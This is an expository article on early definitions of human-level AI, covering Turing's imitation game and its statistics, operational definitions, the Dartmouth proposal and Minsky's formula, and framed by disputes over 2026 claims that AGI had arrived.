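# Early definitions of human-level AI, from the imitation game to the employment test

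## What a definition of human-level AI has to settle

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is a machine that matches people across the range of what people can do. The idea is about as old as the electronic computer. Between 1950 and 2005, several founders of the field proposed different standards for such a machine. The British mathematician Alan Turing wrote of a machine that could pass for a person in typed conversation. Half a century later, the American computer scientist Nils Nilsson wrote of machines that could do the jobs people do for pay. Definitions proposed in between required common sense, sensible action in any real situation, or the ability to do whatever takes intelligence in a person. A machine might meet one of these standards but not the others, so when human-level AI will arrive, or whether it already has, depends on which standard is used.

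### Why the phrase needs a definition

A definition of human-level AI has to set a threshold for both how well a machine performs and how many kinds of task it can do. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the science journalist George Musser contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text), which were barely articulate but general. Human ability provides no obvious threshold for either, because people differ enormously in skill and no single person can do everything that people can do.

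A dispute in September 2026 depended on how people defined artificial general intelligence (AGI, a later near-synonym for human-level AI). OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally AGI was already here. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society, in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), pointed out that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold. According to the consultancy Forrester, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to "no evidence and no definitions" within hours of Huang's post. Musser observed that AGI came several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. People could accept every score that Astra had earned and still disagree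 about whether it was AGI. Forecasts can differ for the same reason, since someone who expects human-level AI in 2030 may have a different machine in mind from someone who expects it in 2060.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought that ordinary usage could not settle whether machines can think. If the meanings of "machine" and "think" depended on how people commonly use the words, he wrote, a Gallup poll could answer the question, which he called absurd. He replaced the question with one in more exact words.

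The computer scientist John McCarthy argued in *From Here to Human-Level AI* that many useful concepts are approximate, and that trying to define them precisely is a waste of time because different attempts will give different results. His example was Mount Everest. For many rocks, there is no truth about whether they are part of the mountain, yet it is simply true that Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay climbed it in 1953. McCarthy was writing about common-sense knowledge, not the term "human-level AI", but his point partly applies to it. It is clear without a definition that a pocket calculator falls short. An approximate concept is less helpful for deciding whether human-level AI has arrived, because that question is about where the boundary lies.

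### Operational definitions

One way to draw a boundary is to give an operational definition, which states what observation would show that the thing is present. For example, a liquid is an acid if it turns blue litmus paper red. The idea goes back to the Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Bridgman had reached pressures in his laboratory at which every known gauge broke down, so he had to ask how he could know what pressure he had produced. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), he proposed that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations by which we measure it.

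Bridgman used length to explain the idea. We measure a room with a ruler and the distance to the moon by timing a beam of light. Strictly speaking, these different operations define different concepts, which should have different names. He allowed physicists to keep using one word for both if the two methods gave the same number wherever both worked.

That condition matters for human-level AI because an interrogator reading typed answers and an employer reviewing a month's work carry out different operations. Using one name for both would do no harm if they always reached the same verdict, but a program might chat like a person and still be unable to fix a leaking pipe.

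Bridgman also insisted that small details of procedure can matter. Measuring a moving streetcar requires jumping aboard with the ruler, and he asked whether it made a difference to jump on from the front or from behind. Such details can also affect AI test results. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that a system must work out without instructions. In the September 2026 results that the AGI Society collected, the same model, Astra, scored 62.7% through the standard software connection and 99.9% on the same puzzles through one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

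Philosophers now mostly regard Bridgman's theory of meaning as extreme, but one can use operational definitions without accepting it. On Bridgman's view, a good enough test would define human-level intelligence. The AI researcher Pei Wang (2022) argues in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* that a property needs a clear definition before anyone can measure it, and that intelligence lacks one. Until we know what a test is meant to measure, Wang holds, we cannot tell whether it is any good. Much of the argument over the early definitions is about whether the test or the concept should come first.

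### Three families of criteria

Most of the early definitions belong to one of three families.

A machine meets a behavioral criterion when nobody can tell its behavior from a person's or, more loosely, when we would call the same behavior intelligent in a person. For example, a customer typing to a shop's help desk may be unable to tell whether a clerk or a program is replying. James Slagle gave the looser version in a 1971 textbook, writing that researchers try to get machines to show behavior that we call intelligent in human beings. William Rapaport quotes him in *Some Definitions of "Artificial Intelligence"*.

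A machine meets a task-list criterion when it can do everything on a list of abilities or tasks. In a driving test, for example, the candidate must manage every item on the examiner's sheet, such as reversing, parking and the emergency stop. How well the test works depends on who wrote the sheet and on whether a candidate could learn the items without learning to drive.

A machine meets an employment-based criterion for human-level AI when it can do the work that people do for pay. For example, a machine given a trial month in a payroll office can do the job if the staff are paid the right amount on the right day. OpenAI's charter uses this kind of criterion, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Hanna and Bender, *The Myth of AGI*, 2025). Hanna and Bender, who are critics of the industry, think that definitions of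 AGI mostly suit the economic arrangements of whoever offers them, which is at least a reason to check what a company's definition leaves out.

The families overlap, since conversation is a task and a job is a bundle of tasks. The employment-based criterion differs from other lists because its items come from the labor market rather than from the author. Wang sorts conceptions of AI into five kinds, two of which fit none of the three families well. One judges a machine by its likeness to the human brain, and the other by its conformity to a general principle such as rationality. But Wang also notes that nearly every school ends up evaluating its systems by whether they accomplish tasks.

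### Five questions to put to any definition

A definition of human-level AI has to specify what we observe. Turing's interrogator reads only typed answers. An employer looks at finished work. McCarthy cared about the conditions under which a program succeeds, especially whether it can cope when no one has decided beforehand which facts matter. The philosopher John Searle denied that any observation of behavior could show that a machine has a mind.

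A definition of human-level AI has to say whether the standard is average adults, trained professionals or the best people alive. One that mentions only "humans" leaves the choice to the reader. Turing was aware of this by 1947, when he said in a lecture that he expected it would be quite easy to make a computer beat an average chess player, but that he would not think such a victory very significant. He also asked for what he called fair play for machines. We overlook the blunders a mathematician makes when trying out new methods and give him another chance, so, he argued, we should not require a machine to be infallible.

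A definition of human-level AI has to settle whether the machine needs a body. Turing's 1950 proposal drew a fairly sharp line between physical and intellectual capacities, which he considered an advantage. He did not want to penalize a machine for doing poorly in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. A standard based on jobs cannot draw that line as easily, because jobs such as bricklaying and nursing involve physical work.

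A definition of human-level AI has to settle who judges whether a system has met it. Turing gave the decision to an average interrogator with no special training in catching machines. An employment-based criterion gives it to whoever pays for the work. In September 2026, the first people to announce success were the president of the company that had built the model and the head of a company that sells the chips. ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, has cautioned that even a perfect result on its benchmark would not prove that a system is AGI.

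*Must one system do everything?* People have built separate machines that play chess, translate and weld, and a collection of such specialists could in principle do much of what people do. Whether the collection counts as human-level AI depends on the definition. This question is now practical. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. By the company's account, a more capable internal model generated the proof, and Astra then formalized and verified it. The AGI Society warned against crediting Astra with the discovery, since abilities spread over several systems are not necessarily abilities of any one of them.

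### Definition, test, goal and forecast

Early writers on the subject often did several things in one sentence, and later readers have quarreled over which of them they were doing.

A definition of a word has to hold in every case, including imaginary ones, but a test for whether the word applies can be good without covering every case. Jack Copeland's example, in an introduction to Turing's 1950 paper, is that someone who breathes spontaneously is alive, but someone can be alive without breathing spontaneously. Copeland thinks Turing offered a test in this sense. Turing allowed that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still lose the imitation game because it thought so differently from a man. He called the game a "criterion" for thinking, and said in a later discussion that he was not trying to give a definition.

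Claude Shannon and McCarthy read Turing's test as a definition of thinking. In 1956 they praised it for being operational, but objected that a machine could pass by merely looking up each reply in an enormous dictionary. Copeland replies that such a machine could exist only in a world very unlike ours, so it would refute a definition but not a practical test. That seems right, though it depends on reading Turing as making a claim about machines that someone could really build.

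A research goal can be well or badly chosen, but it can't be true or false. In 1971, Nilsson wrote that the goal of AI was to build machines that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence. He was stating the field's purpose, and he gave no way to tell when it had been achieved.

A forecast adds a date to a definition, and the definition can still be sound if the forecast fails. In his best-known sentence, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. His original test used a different pass mark, which compared the machine with a human player. It asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often with the machine as when a man pretends to be a woman. The two standards coincide only if men fool the interrogator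 about 30 per cent of the time.

The proposal for the 1956 summer study at Dartmouth College, which gave the field its name, mixes the categories even more thoroughly. The passage that Rapaport reprints begins with the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. It then sets the goals of building machines that use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. It forecasts a significant advance on one or more of these goals in a single summer. The goals could be turned into a task-list criterion, but the four researchers wrote them as a plan of work.

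### The main texts in order

- 1947: Turing lectures to the London Mathematical Society on a planned computer and on whether such machines could show intelligence.
- 1948: Turing, in the report *Intelligent Machinery*, describes a restricted form of his later test.
- 1950: Turing publishes the imitation game in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*.
- 1955: McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Shannon write the Dartmouth proposal.
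- 1959: McCarthy proposes the Advice Taker, a program meant to reason with common sense.
- 1960: Herbert Simon considers whether machines will come to manage the corporation.
- 1965: Simon, in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, predicts machines able to do any work a man can do.
- 1968: Minsky defines AI by the things that would require intelligence if men did them.
- 1976: Allen Newell and Simon set out the idea of general intelligent action.
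- 1980: Searle argues that running a program is not enough for having a mind.
- 1988: Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children*, observes that machines find adult reasoning easier than a small child's perception and movement.
- 2005: Nilsson proposes the employment test.

The list starts in 1947 because McCarthy held that the first scientific discussion of human-level machine intelligence was "apparently" Turing's (1947) *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*. He thought Turing's 1950 paper expanded on the idea as a goal but did not explain how to reach it.

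Most of the lecture concerns hardware and programming, but the end supports McCarthy's view. There Turing imagined a machine that could alter its own instructions until they had changed out of all recognition, while still producing worthwhile results. He compared it to a pupil who had learned much from his master and added much more by his own work. At that point, Turing felt, "one is obliged to regard the machine as showing intelligence". He also expected the machine to take over in time from the experts who programmed it, unless they protected their jobs by wrapping the work in mystery and "well chosen gibberish". The lecture gives no procedure for deciding whether a given machine shows intelligence, but Turing supplied one three years later.

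## Turing: a machine that passes for a person in conversation

### The chess experiment of 1948

The earliest version of Turing's test used chess. In *Intelligent Machinery*, a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, he described an experiment with three people. A and C are rather poor chess players. B operates a "paper machine", working out moves by following written rules with pencil and paper, as a computer would. C plays from another room against either A or the paper machine. Turing thought C might find it quite difficult to tell which opponent he had, and said he had carried out a less tidy form of the experiment. The philosopher Proudfoot (2020) points out in *Rethinking Turing’s test and the philosophical implications* that a person with a rule sheet was the only programmable computer within easy reach in 1948.

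The experiment comes in a passage headed "Intelligence as an emotional concept". Turing wrote there that whether something strikes us as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict what it does, we are little tempted to see it as intelligent. Two people can therefore disagree about whether the same machine is intelligent because one of them has worked out its rules.

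### The imitation game

In 1950 Turing extended the experiment from chess to conversation on almost any subject. He began with a party game for a man, a woman and an interrogator, who sits in another room and knows the other two only as X and Y. The interrogator has to say which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. If asked about his hair, he might claim that it is shingled, with strands about nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator, but if she insists that she is the woman, the man can type the same thing.

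A machine then takes the man's part. It does well if the interrogator guesses wrong as often as in the original game, when a man was the deceiver.

All the messages are typed, ideally over a teleprinter, so that the interrogator can't identify the players by their voices. The players may brag about their strength or beauty, but the interrogator cannot demand a demonstration. Turing also suggested putting the competitors in a "telepathy-proof room", because he thought the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming and a telepathic human could guess hidden cards better than a computer.

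His sample answers show that he expected a computer in this game to hide what it does better than people as well as what it does worse. When asked for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, it declines, saying it never could write poetry. When asked to add 34957 and 70764, it waits about thirty seconds and replies 105621, which is a hundred too low.

Turing called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion, and spent several pages making its replacement exact. He admitted only digital computers to the game, but argued that this excluded very little, because a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any machine that moves in definite steps from one state to another. The question about all such machines therefore becomes whether a particular computer could play the game satisfactorily if it had more storage, more speed and a suitable program. Turing saw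 little point in immediately trying the experiment on the computers of 1950, because he was asking what imaginable computers could do.

### Why a failure proves little

A machine could think and still lose the game if it thought very differently from a man. Turing considered this a very strong objection. He pointed out that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away immediately by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. He replied only that if someone does build a machine that plays well, the objection need not trouble us.

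That reply covers only machines that pass, so Turing offered the game as a sufficient sign of thinking, not a necessary one. This matters for human-level AI because a machine could run a factory and prove new theorems, yet type in a way that any interrogator would recognize as a machine's within a minute. If it lost the game, we would learn almost nothing about how closely its abilities matched ours.

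### The forecast and its arithmetic

Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making a correct identification after five minutes.

Turing measured storage in binary digits, so 10⁹ is about 125 megabytes. That was roughly six thousand times the capacity of the Manchester computer he was using, and half his estimate for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Estimates of the brain's capacity ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ digits. Turing favored the low end and supposed that most of the brain's storage held visual impressions, so 10⁹ digits should be enough for the imitation game, "at any rate against a blind man".

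If the interrogator is right at most 70 per cent of the time, the interrogator is wrong at least 30 per cent of the time. Copeland (2004) notes in *The Essential Turing* that some commentators have reversed the figures and reported that Turing expected machines to fool people 70 per cent of the time. If the machine were truly indistinguishable from a person, the interrogator would have to guess and would be wrong half the time.

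If an interrogator recognizes the machine for certain in a fraction *k* of sessions and guesses at random in the rest, the chance of a correct verdict is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, which equals 0.7 when *k* is 0.4. Turing's forecast could therefore come true even if interrogators recognized the machine for certain in two sessions out of five.

Turing suggested using a number of interrogators and compiling statistics, but he did not say how many sessions to run. If a machine fools the interrogator in 30 per cent of *n* sessions, the standard error of that figure is √(0.3 × 0.7/*n*), and a 95 per cent range extends about two standard errors either way.

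| Sessions | Wrong verdicts | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9 | 8.4 points | 14% to 46% |
| 100 | 30 | 4.6 points | 21% to 39% |

With 30 sessions, a machine whose true rate is 20 per cent would reach the 30 per cent mark about one time in eight. With 100 sessions, it would do so about one time in ninety. Both ranges exclude 50 per cent, so even the smaller experiment would be fair evidence that interrogators could tell the machine from a person. These figures assume independent sessions, and repeated sessions with the same interrogator would provide less evidence.

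The pass mark based on the game with a man and a woman is harder to apply, because testers must also measure how often the man fools the interrogator. If men and machines each fooled the interrogator in 9 out of 30 games, their true rates could still differ by more than 20 percentage points in either direction.

### The jury of 1952

In January 1952 the BBC broadcast a discussion between Turing, the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. Asked to define thinking, Turing said he could probably say only that it was a sort of buzzing that went on inside his head. He proposed a test instead, and suggested calling machines that passed it "Grade A" to avoid assuming that they could think.

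Turing had replaced the single interrogator with a jury whose members should not be experts on machines. The jury questions one hidden witness at a time and does this repeatedly. Sometimes the witness really is a man, so that jurors can't answer "machine" every time without thinking. The machine may pause or misspell words to seem more human. It passes if it fools "a considerable proportion" of the jury, though Turing did not specify a number.

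Copeland prefers the 1950 arrangement, which puts a man and a machine side by side. When judges in later contests met witnesses one at a time, they often mistook people for machines, apparently because they were determined not to be fooled. The format also changes the score a perfect imitation would get. Judges comparing a man with a perfect imitation could only guess, and would be wrong 50 per cent of the time. Jurors who met one witness at a time would call a perfect imitation human as often as they call real people human, which might be well under half the time if they were suspicious.

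Newman said it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. Turing agreed: "at least 100 years, I should say." Two years earlier he had said about fifty. Copeland thinks the longer estimate was for a more substantial success than fooling an average interrogator for five minutes. That is plausible, but Newman had asked about standing "any chance", which sounds like an easier standard, and the 1950 game had also allowed almost any question. Turing may have just grown more cautious.

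### A machine taught like a child

Turing thought the main obstacle was programming. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket". He wanted a faster way, so he proposed programming a child's mind and then educating it.

Turing hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. An experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He expected this process to be faster than evolution, since an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it.

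Part of the teaching would use rewards and punishments. A punishment would make the machine less likely to repeat whatever had just led to it, and a reward would make it more likely. But these signals carry very little information. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. The machine would therefore also need to take instructions in some language. It would not need legs or perhaps even eyes, because the education of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had shown that two-way communication by some means was enough.

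Turing had tried to teach one such machine, but he considered his method too unorthodox for the attempt to count as a real success. In 1952 he admitted that the machine had learned very slowly and needed a great deal of intervention. Jefferson asked whether Turing or the machine was learning, and Turing said he supposed they both were.

One advantage of an educated machine in the imitation game is that it would make mistakes without being specially coached to, because learned habits are never completely certain. Its teacher would also know little about what was going on inside it. Given what Turing had written in 1948 about predictable machines, that ignorance would make it easier to regard the machine as intelligent.

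### Objections to the standard

Turing answered nine objections in 1950. Three of them dispute whether conversation is the right thing to test.

**Consciousness.** In a 1949 lecture to the Royal College of Surgeons, Jefferson said he would not accept that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that, taken to the extreme, this view means that the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the only way to know that another person thinks is to be that person. Instead of arguing endlessly about this, he wrote, we usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

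He then compared the game to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a pupil understands something or has learned it by rote. In his example, an examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in a sonnet, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss the machine as an easy contrivance if it could keep up answers of this quality. He granted that consciousness is mysterious, but did not think we had to solve the mystery before answering his question.

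The oral examination is a good reply to anyone who suspects the machine of reciting, but a weaker one to Jefferson, who had asked for feeling as well as understanding. Jefferson could also reject the game without doubting that other people have minds, by saying that they probably feel as he does because they have the same kind of body. He argued along these lines in 1952, saying that hunger, fatigue, sexual urges and glands shape human thought and that machines have nothing like them. Turing expected that teaching a machine might produce something like a temper as a by-product, but he thought it would differ from a human temper, so the machine would have to do "quite a bit of acting" to pass.

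**Various disabilities.** Other critics granted that machines could do some things but insisted that no machine would ever do X. Turing collected examples of X, including being kind, having a sense of humor, falling in love, learning from experience and enjoying strawberries and cream. Together the examples amount to a list of tasks for judging machines, though the critics meant them as things no machine could do. Turing thought people were generalizing from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, inflexible and built for one purpose. Much of that inflexibility came from having very little storage.

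Some critics said that machines cannot make mistakes, so an interrogator could expose one with a few sums. Turing answered that the machine would make errors deliberately. He also distinguished mechanical breakdowns from false conclusions, and thought that a machine in perfect working order could still reach the latter. He suspected that many of these critics were thinking of consciousness, because describing how a machine could do what they said it couldn't seldom impressed them. They thought any mechanical method was "really rather base".

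In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what we know how to order it to do. Turing answered a version of this objection, that machines can never surprise us. He wrote that they often surprised him, usually because he had calculated carelessly what they would do. He blamed the objection on the mistaken belief that anyone who knows a fact instantly knows everything that follows from it.

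Surprise alone is a weak test of originality. Turing had a short program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its replies. Nobody would call those replies original. In a 1951 broadcast, which Proudfoot quotes in *An Analysis of Turing’s Criterion for ‘Thinking’* (2022), Turing was inclined to say that a machine had originated something if its program led it to do something interesting that we had not anticipated. Someone still has to judge what is interesting, as a teacher does with a pupil.

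### What Turing meant by it

Scholars disagree about why Turing thought he could replace one question with the other. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* describes three explanations. On the standard, behaviorist reading, thinking is just behaving as if one thinks. The philosopher Ned Block attributed a view of this kind to the test, on which intelligence is a disposition to give sensible verbal responses to whatever anyone says. On the inductive reading, which James Moor defends, doing well in the game is evidence of what is happening inside the machine. Further evidence could then overturn the verdict, for example by showing that the programmer was lucky or the interrogator gullible.

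Proudfoot rejects both readings. She asks why a behaviorist would record the interrogator's mistakes instead of giving the machine a set of tasks, and why the game needs a human rival and a deception. She bases her answer on the 1948 remark about emotional concepts. She thinks Turing understood intelligence as what philosophers now call a response-dependent concept, one that depends partly on how people respond to a thing. Color is the usual example. On one theory, something is red if it looks red to normal people in normal light. On Proudfoot's reading, a computer is intelligent if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted imitation game, which plays the role of normal light.

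Other scholars understand "emotional" differently. Peter Millican thinks Turing was warning us to guard against prejudice in such judgments. Bernardo Gonçalves objects that Proudfoot's criterion would be subjective and would encourage engineers to build machines that merely deceive. Proudfoot replies that hiding the machine and questioning it alongside a person are ways of removing individual bias. Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, accepts that Turing held a response-dependent view, but argues that our responses fix what the word "intelligence" refers to. He thinks this makes the test more resilient against a common kind of objection.

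Proudfoot's reading explains the 1948 passage better than its rivals do, but it doesn't fully account for the 1950 game, in which the interrogator has to say which player is human, not which seems intelligent. An interrogator could find both players highly intelligent and still pick out the machine every time. Turing also said in 1952 that asking whether machines could pass was "not the same" as asking whether they think, only near enough for the discussion. This is a difficulty for any reading on which passing alone settles whether a machine thinks.

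Commentators also disagree about whether the machine must impersonate a woman. Some hold that it must, reading Turing's first description literally. Copeland argues against this in his introduction to Turing's paper. Later in Turing's paper a man plays the truthful part, and in 1952 Turing said that the machine has to pretend to be a man. The evidence favors Copeland, but having the machine impersonate a woman has one experimental advantage, since it would compare men and machines at the same task. The usual version compares how well a machine imitates a human with how well a man imitates a woman.

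Some readers doubt that Turing had a theory of intelligence in mind. Aaron Sloman reads the paper as a technological prediction that gave Turing a framework for answering critics. Robin Gandy, a friend to whom Turing read passages aloud, remembered it as propaganda meant to make people take thinking machines seriously. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, a BBC official named Holme thought before the broadcasts that Turing had done little more than "declare his faith" in what engineers could soon achieve.

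## Dartmouth and Minsky: machines doing what would take intelligence in a person

Turing's game gives a single verdict on a whole machine. A few years later, the researchers who organized AI as a field in the United States started from the parts of intelligence and asked which ones they could program. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked the Rockefeller Foundation to help pay for ten people to study the subject for two months in the summer of 1956.

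### A list of faculties

The Dartmouth proposal opens with the conjecture that researchers could describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that "a machine can be made to simulate it." If this is true, someone could in principle build a machine with every feature of human intelligence, which would be human-level AI by most standards. But the four proposers did not list the features or explain how to tell a good simulation from a poor one.

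The Dartmouth proposal listed four aims for the summer, the first of which was to make machines use language. McCarthy planned to construct an artificial language in which arguments that are short in English would also be short. A computer would be able to use this language to make guesses and describe its own progress.

The second aim was to make machines form abstractions and concepts. Minsky argued that a machine learning by trial and error would make painfully slow progress unless it could abstract from what it sensed. He hoped to build one that would form an internal model of its surroundings and try out solutions in that model before acting. He wrote that its actions would then look rather clever, and that we would have to regard its behavior as rather "imaginative".

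The third aim was to solve kinds of problems "now reserved for humans". The word "now" ties this aim to 1955, because a kind of problem is no longer reserved for humans once a machine solves it.

The fourth aim was to make machines improve themselves, which the proposers thought a truly intelligent machine would probably do. They mentioned existing schemes for this but did not describe any.

The proposal also lists seven aspects of the problem, which partly overlap with the aims.

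| Aspect | What the proposers wrote about it |
|---|---|
| Automatic computers | Computers may be too slow and small to simulate the brain's higher functions, but the main obstacle is our inability to write programs that make full use of them |
| Language | Much of human thought may consist of manipulating words by rules of reasoning and conjecture |
| Neuron nets | How could hypothetical nerve cells form concepts? |
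| Size of a calculation | Trying every possible answer is inefficient, so the field needs a way to measure efficiency |
| Self-improvement | Researchers can probably study this in the abstract |
| Abstractions | Researchers should classify them and describe how machines could form them from sensory data |
| Randomness and creativity | Creative thinking may be competent thinking plus some randomness, guided by intuition |

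Language, self-improvement, abstraction and creativity are abilities that people have to varying degrees. Computers, neuron nets and a theory of calculation are tools for producing them, and a machine could match people even if its builders never used a neuron net.

None of the abilities has a pass mark, so a program that understood fifty words and one that could discuss a novel would both count as using language. Shannon's individual plan did include a scale of difficulty: he wanted to begin with simple surroundings and work up by easy stages toward proving theorems, writing music and playing chess. He did not say which stage would match human ability.

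The proposers estimated that the project would cost $13,500. McCarthy recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) that the foundation gave $7,500, that most people came for short and different periods, and that there was no real joint work. He called the direct scientific results meager. He valued the name most. Shannon had wanted a modest title, with no hint of machine intelligence, for a book the two men were editing. For the summer project McCarthy wanted to "nail the flag to the mast", so he chose "artificial intelligence". He believed it helped the field to have its long-term goal in its name, though nobody had yet written down how to tell when the field had reached that goal.

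### A definition for a mailing list

The clearest definition in the Dartmouth papers describes the AI problem, "for the present purpose", as making a machine "behave in ways that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". It appears in the introductory note to a list of names and addresses at the end of the typescript.

This sentence must be later than the 1955 proposal, though it is easy to mistake for part of it. The list includes people who had taken part in the summer project or visited it, so the note dates from the summer of 1956 or afterwards. The reprint of the proposal in *AI Magazine* leaves out the list and the note.

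The note was meant to explain who would receive documents about the subject. The names included the psychologist George Miller, the mathematician John Nash and an Air Force captain. A definition for this purpose should be broad enough to cover anyone working on checkers, nerve nets or logical proofs, but it doesn't need to specify when the work will be finished.

Like Turing's test, the Dartmouth definition judges a machine by its behavior, but it is looser because the machine does not have to pass for a person. Turing had worried that a machine might think so differently from a man that it would lose the imitation game. Under the Dartmouth wording, such a machine could be easily recognized as a machine and still qualify, as long as we would call a person intelligent for doing what it did.

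### Minsky's view of intelligence

In 1961 Minsky surveyed the young field in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, published in the journal of the Institute of Radio Engineers. He wrote that there was "of course" no generally accepted theory of intelligence and warned that his own analysis might be controversial. Without a theory, he relied on a shared sense of what is hard for people, drawing his examples from game-playing, theorem-proving, pattern recognition and other areas that "would seem to require some intelligence".

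Most of the problems in the survey are well defined, meaning there is a systematic way to decide whether a proposed solution is acceptable. Minsky pointed out that all such problems are in one sense trivial, because a machine can try every possibility until it finds a solution. In practice this takes far too long. A complete search of checkers involves about 10⁴⁰ move choices, and one of chess about 10¹²⁰. Even a computer made from all the particles in our galaxy could not finish the chess search.

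Minsky therefore treated intelligence largely as a matter of avoiding useless search, and divided the subject into five areas:

- Search is the basic process of generating possible solutions and testing them.
- Pattern recognition lets a machine classify a problem, so that it uses each method only where the method is likely to work.
- Learning directs the search according to earlier experience.
- Planning replaces the original search with a much smaller one, after an analysis of the situation.
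- Induction lets a machine build models of its surroundings, which it needs for handling broad classes of problems.

Minsky doubted that any one simple mechanism would be enough for an intelligent machine, and thought it would probably need many, arranged in hierarchies. He suggested that steady, small improvements at one level might look like a sudden jump of "insight" at another. If so, a person's insight could also come from ordinary steps that we don't see.

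Minsky gave his best-known definition of AI in 1968, in *Semantic Information Processing*, a collection of research papers he edited. He called it the science of making machines do things that "would require intelligence if done by men". Nilsson's 1971 goal, which Rapaport reprints, is almost the same: machines for tasks "normally requiring human intelligence".

Nilsson had helped develop Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. According to Cyberneticzoo's page on Shakey, the original project proposal described robots that would perform tasks "normally thought to require human intelligence" and gave their purpose as automatic reconnaissance.

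The small differences between these wordings matter. A survey could discover what people would *call* intelligent, or what they *think* requires intelligence, but people can be wrong about whether a task really *requires* it. Suppose a program uses a simple trick to do a task that people think requires intelligence. On the first kind of wording, the program counts as AI until people change their minds. On Minsky's wording, we can either count it as AI because people would still need intelligence for the task, or conclude that the task never required intelligence. People who regularly draw the second conclusion produce the AI effect, in which tasks stop counting as requiring intelligence once machines can do them.

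Minsky's formula places few limits on a machine's method, as his own point about exhaustive search shows. An impossibly fast computer could play perfect chess by examining every line of play. It would be doing something that requires intelligence in a man, but with none of the techniques that Minsky thought intelligence depended on. Shannon and McCarthy had made a similar objection to Turing's test, imagining a machine that looked up its replies in an enormous dictionary. Nobody can build either machine, so the objection is weak for chess and conversation, but it is stronger for long multiplication, which takes some intelligence in a person and almost none in a pocket calculator.

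### How good, and at how many things

Minsky's formula compares machines with people but does not specify which people or how well they perform. Even a bad chess player uses intelligence, so a program that plays bad chess is doing something that would require intelligence in a person. In 1961 Minsky described programs that proved theorems "of rather undistinguished character" and game-playing programs that occasionally beat their designers. He considered these programs first steps toward AI, and his later formula was broad enough to include them.

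A program that only plays checkers qualifies as AI under this formula, because one task that takes intelligence in people is enough. A definition of human-level AI would have to require a machine to do *everything* that takes intelligence in people, and specify how well. That is a far stronger condition, and someone can accept the original formula without accepting it.

Many early researchers may not have thought the gap was wide. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, quotes a 1983 account by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck. In their telling, the first generation believed that the same few principles underlay all intelligent behavior, and that researchers could isolate them in chess as easily as anywhere else. If that were true, a program that played great chess would already have most of what it needed to do everything else.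 Feigenbaum and McCorduck remarked that somebody should have noticed how many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional.

In *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, Minsky and Papert (1970) wrote that programs for hard technical problems had become almost routine, as long as the necessary knowledge could take a fairly restricted form. Their examples were DENDRAL, a chemistry program at Stanford, and MATHLAB, a mathematics program at MIT. AI techniques were also generally quite advanced by human standards on puzzles, games and other "toy" problems. But on problems that required an understanding of space, time, economics or people's desires, they wrote, programs "hardly approach the competence of a small child".

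Minsky and Papert also explained that a system is more general if its builders do not have to rebuild it whenever its problems change slightly. An examiner could test this by changing the rules of a game or the layout of a room and seeing whether the program still worked. Minsky's 1968 formula includes no such condition, so a program that failed completely after a small change would still satisfy it.

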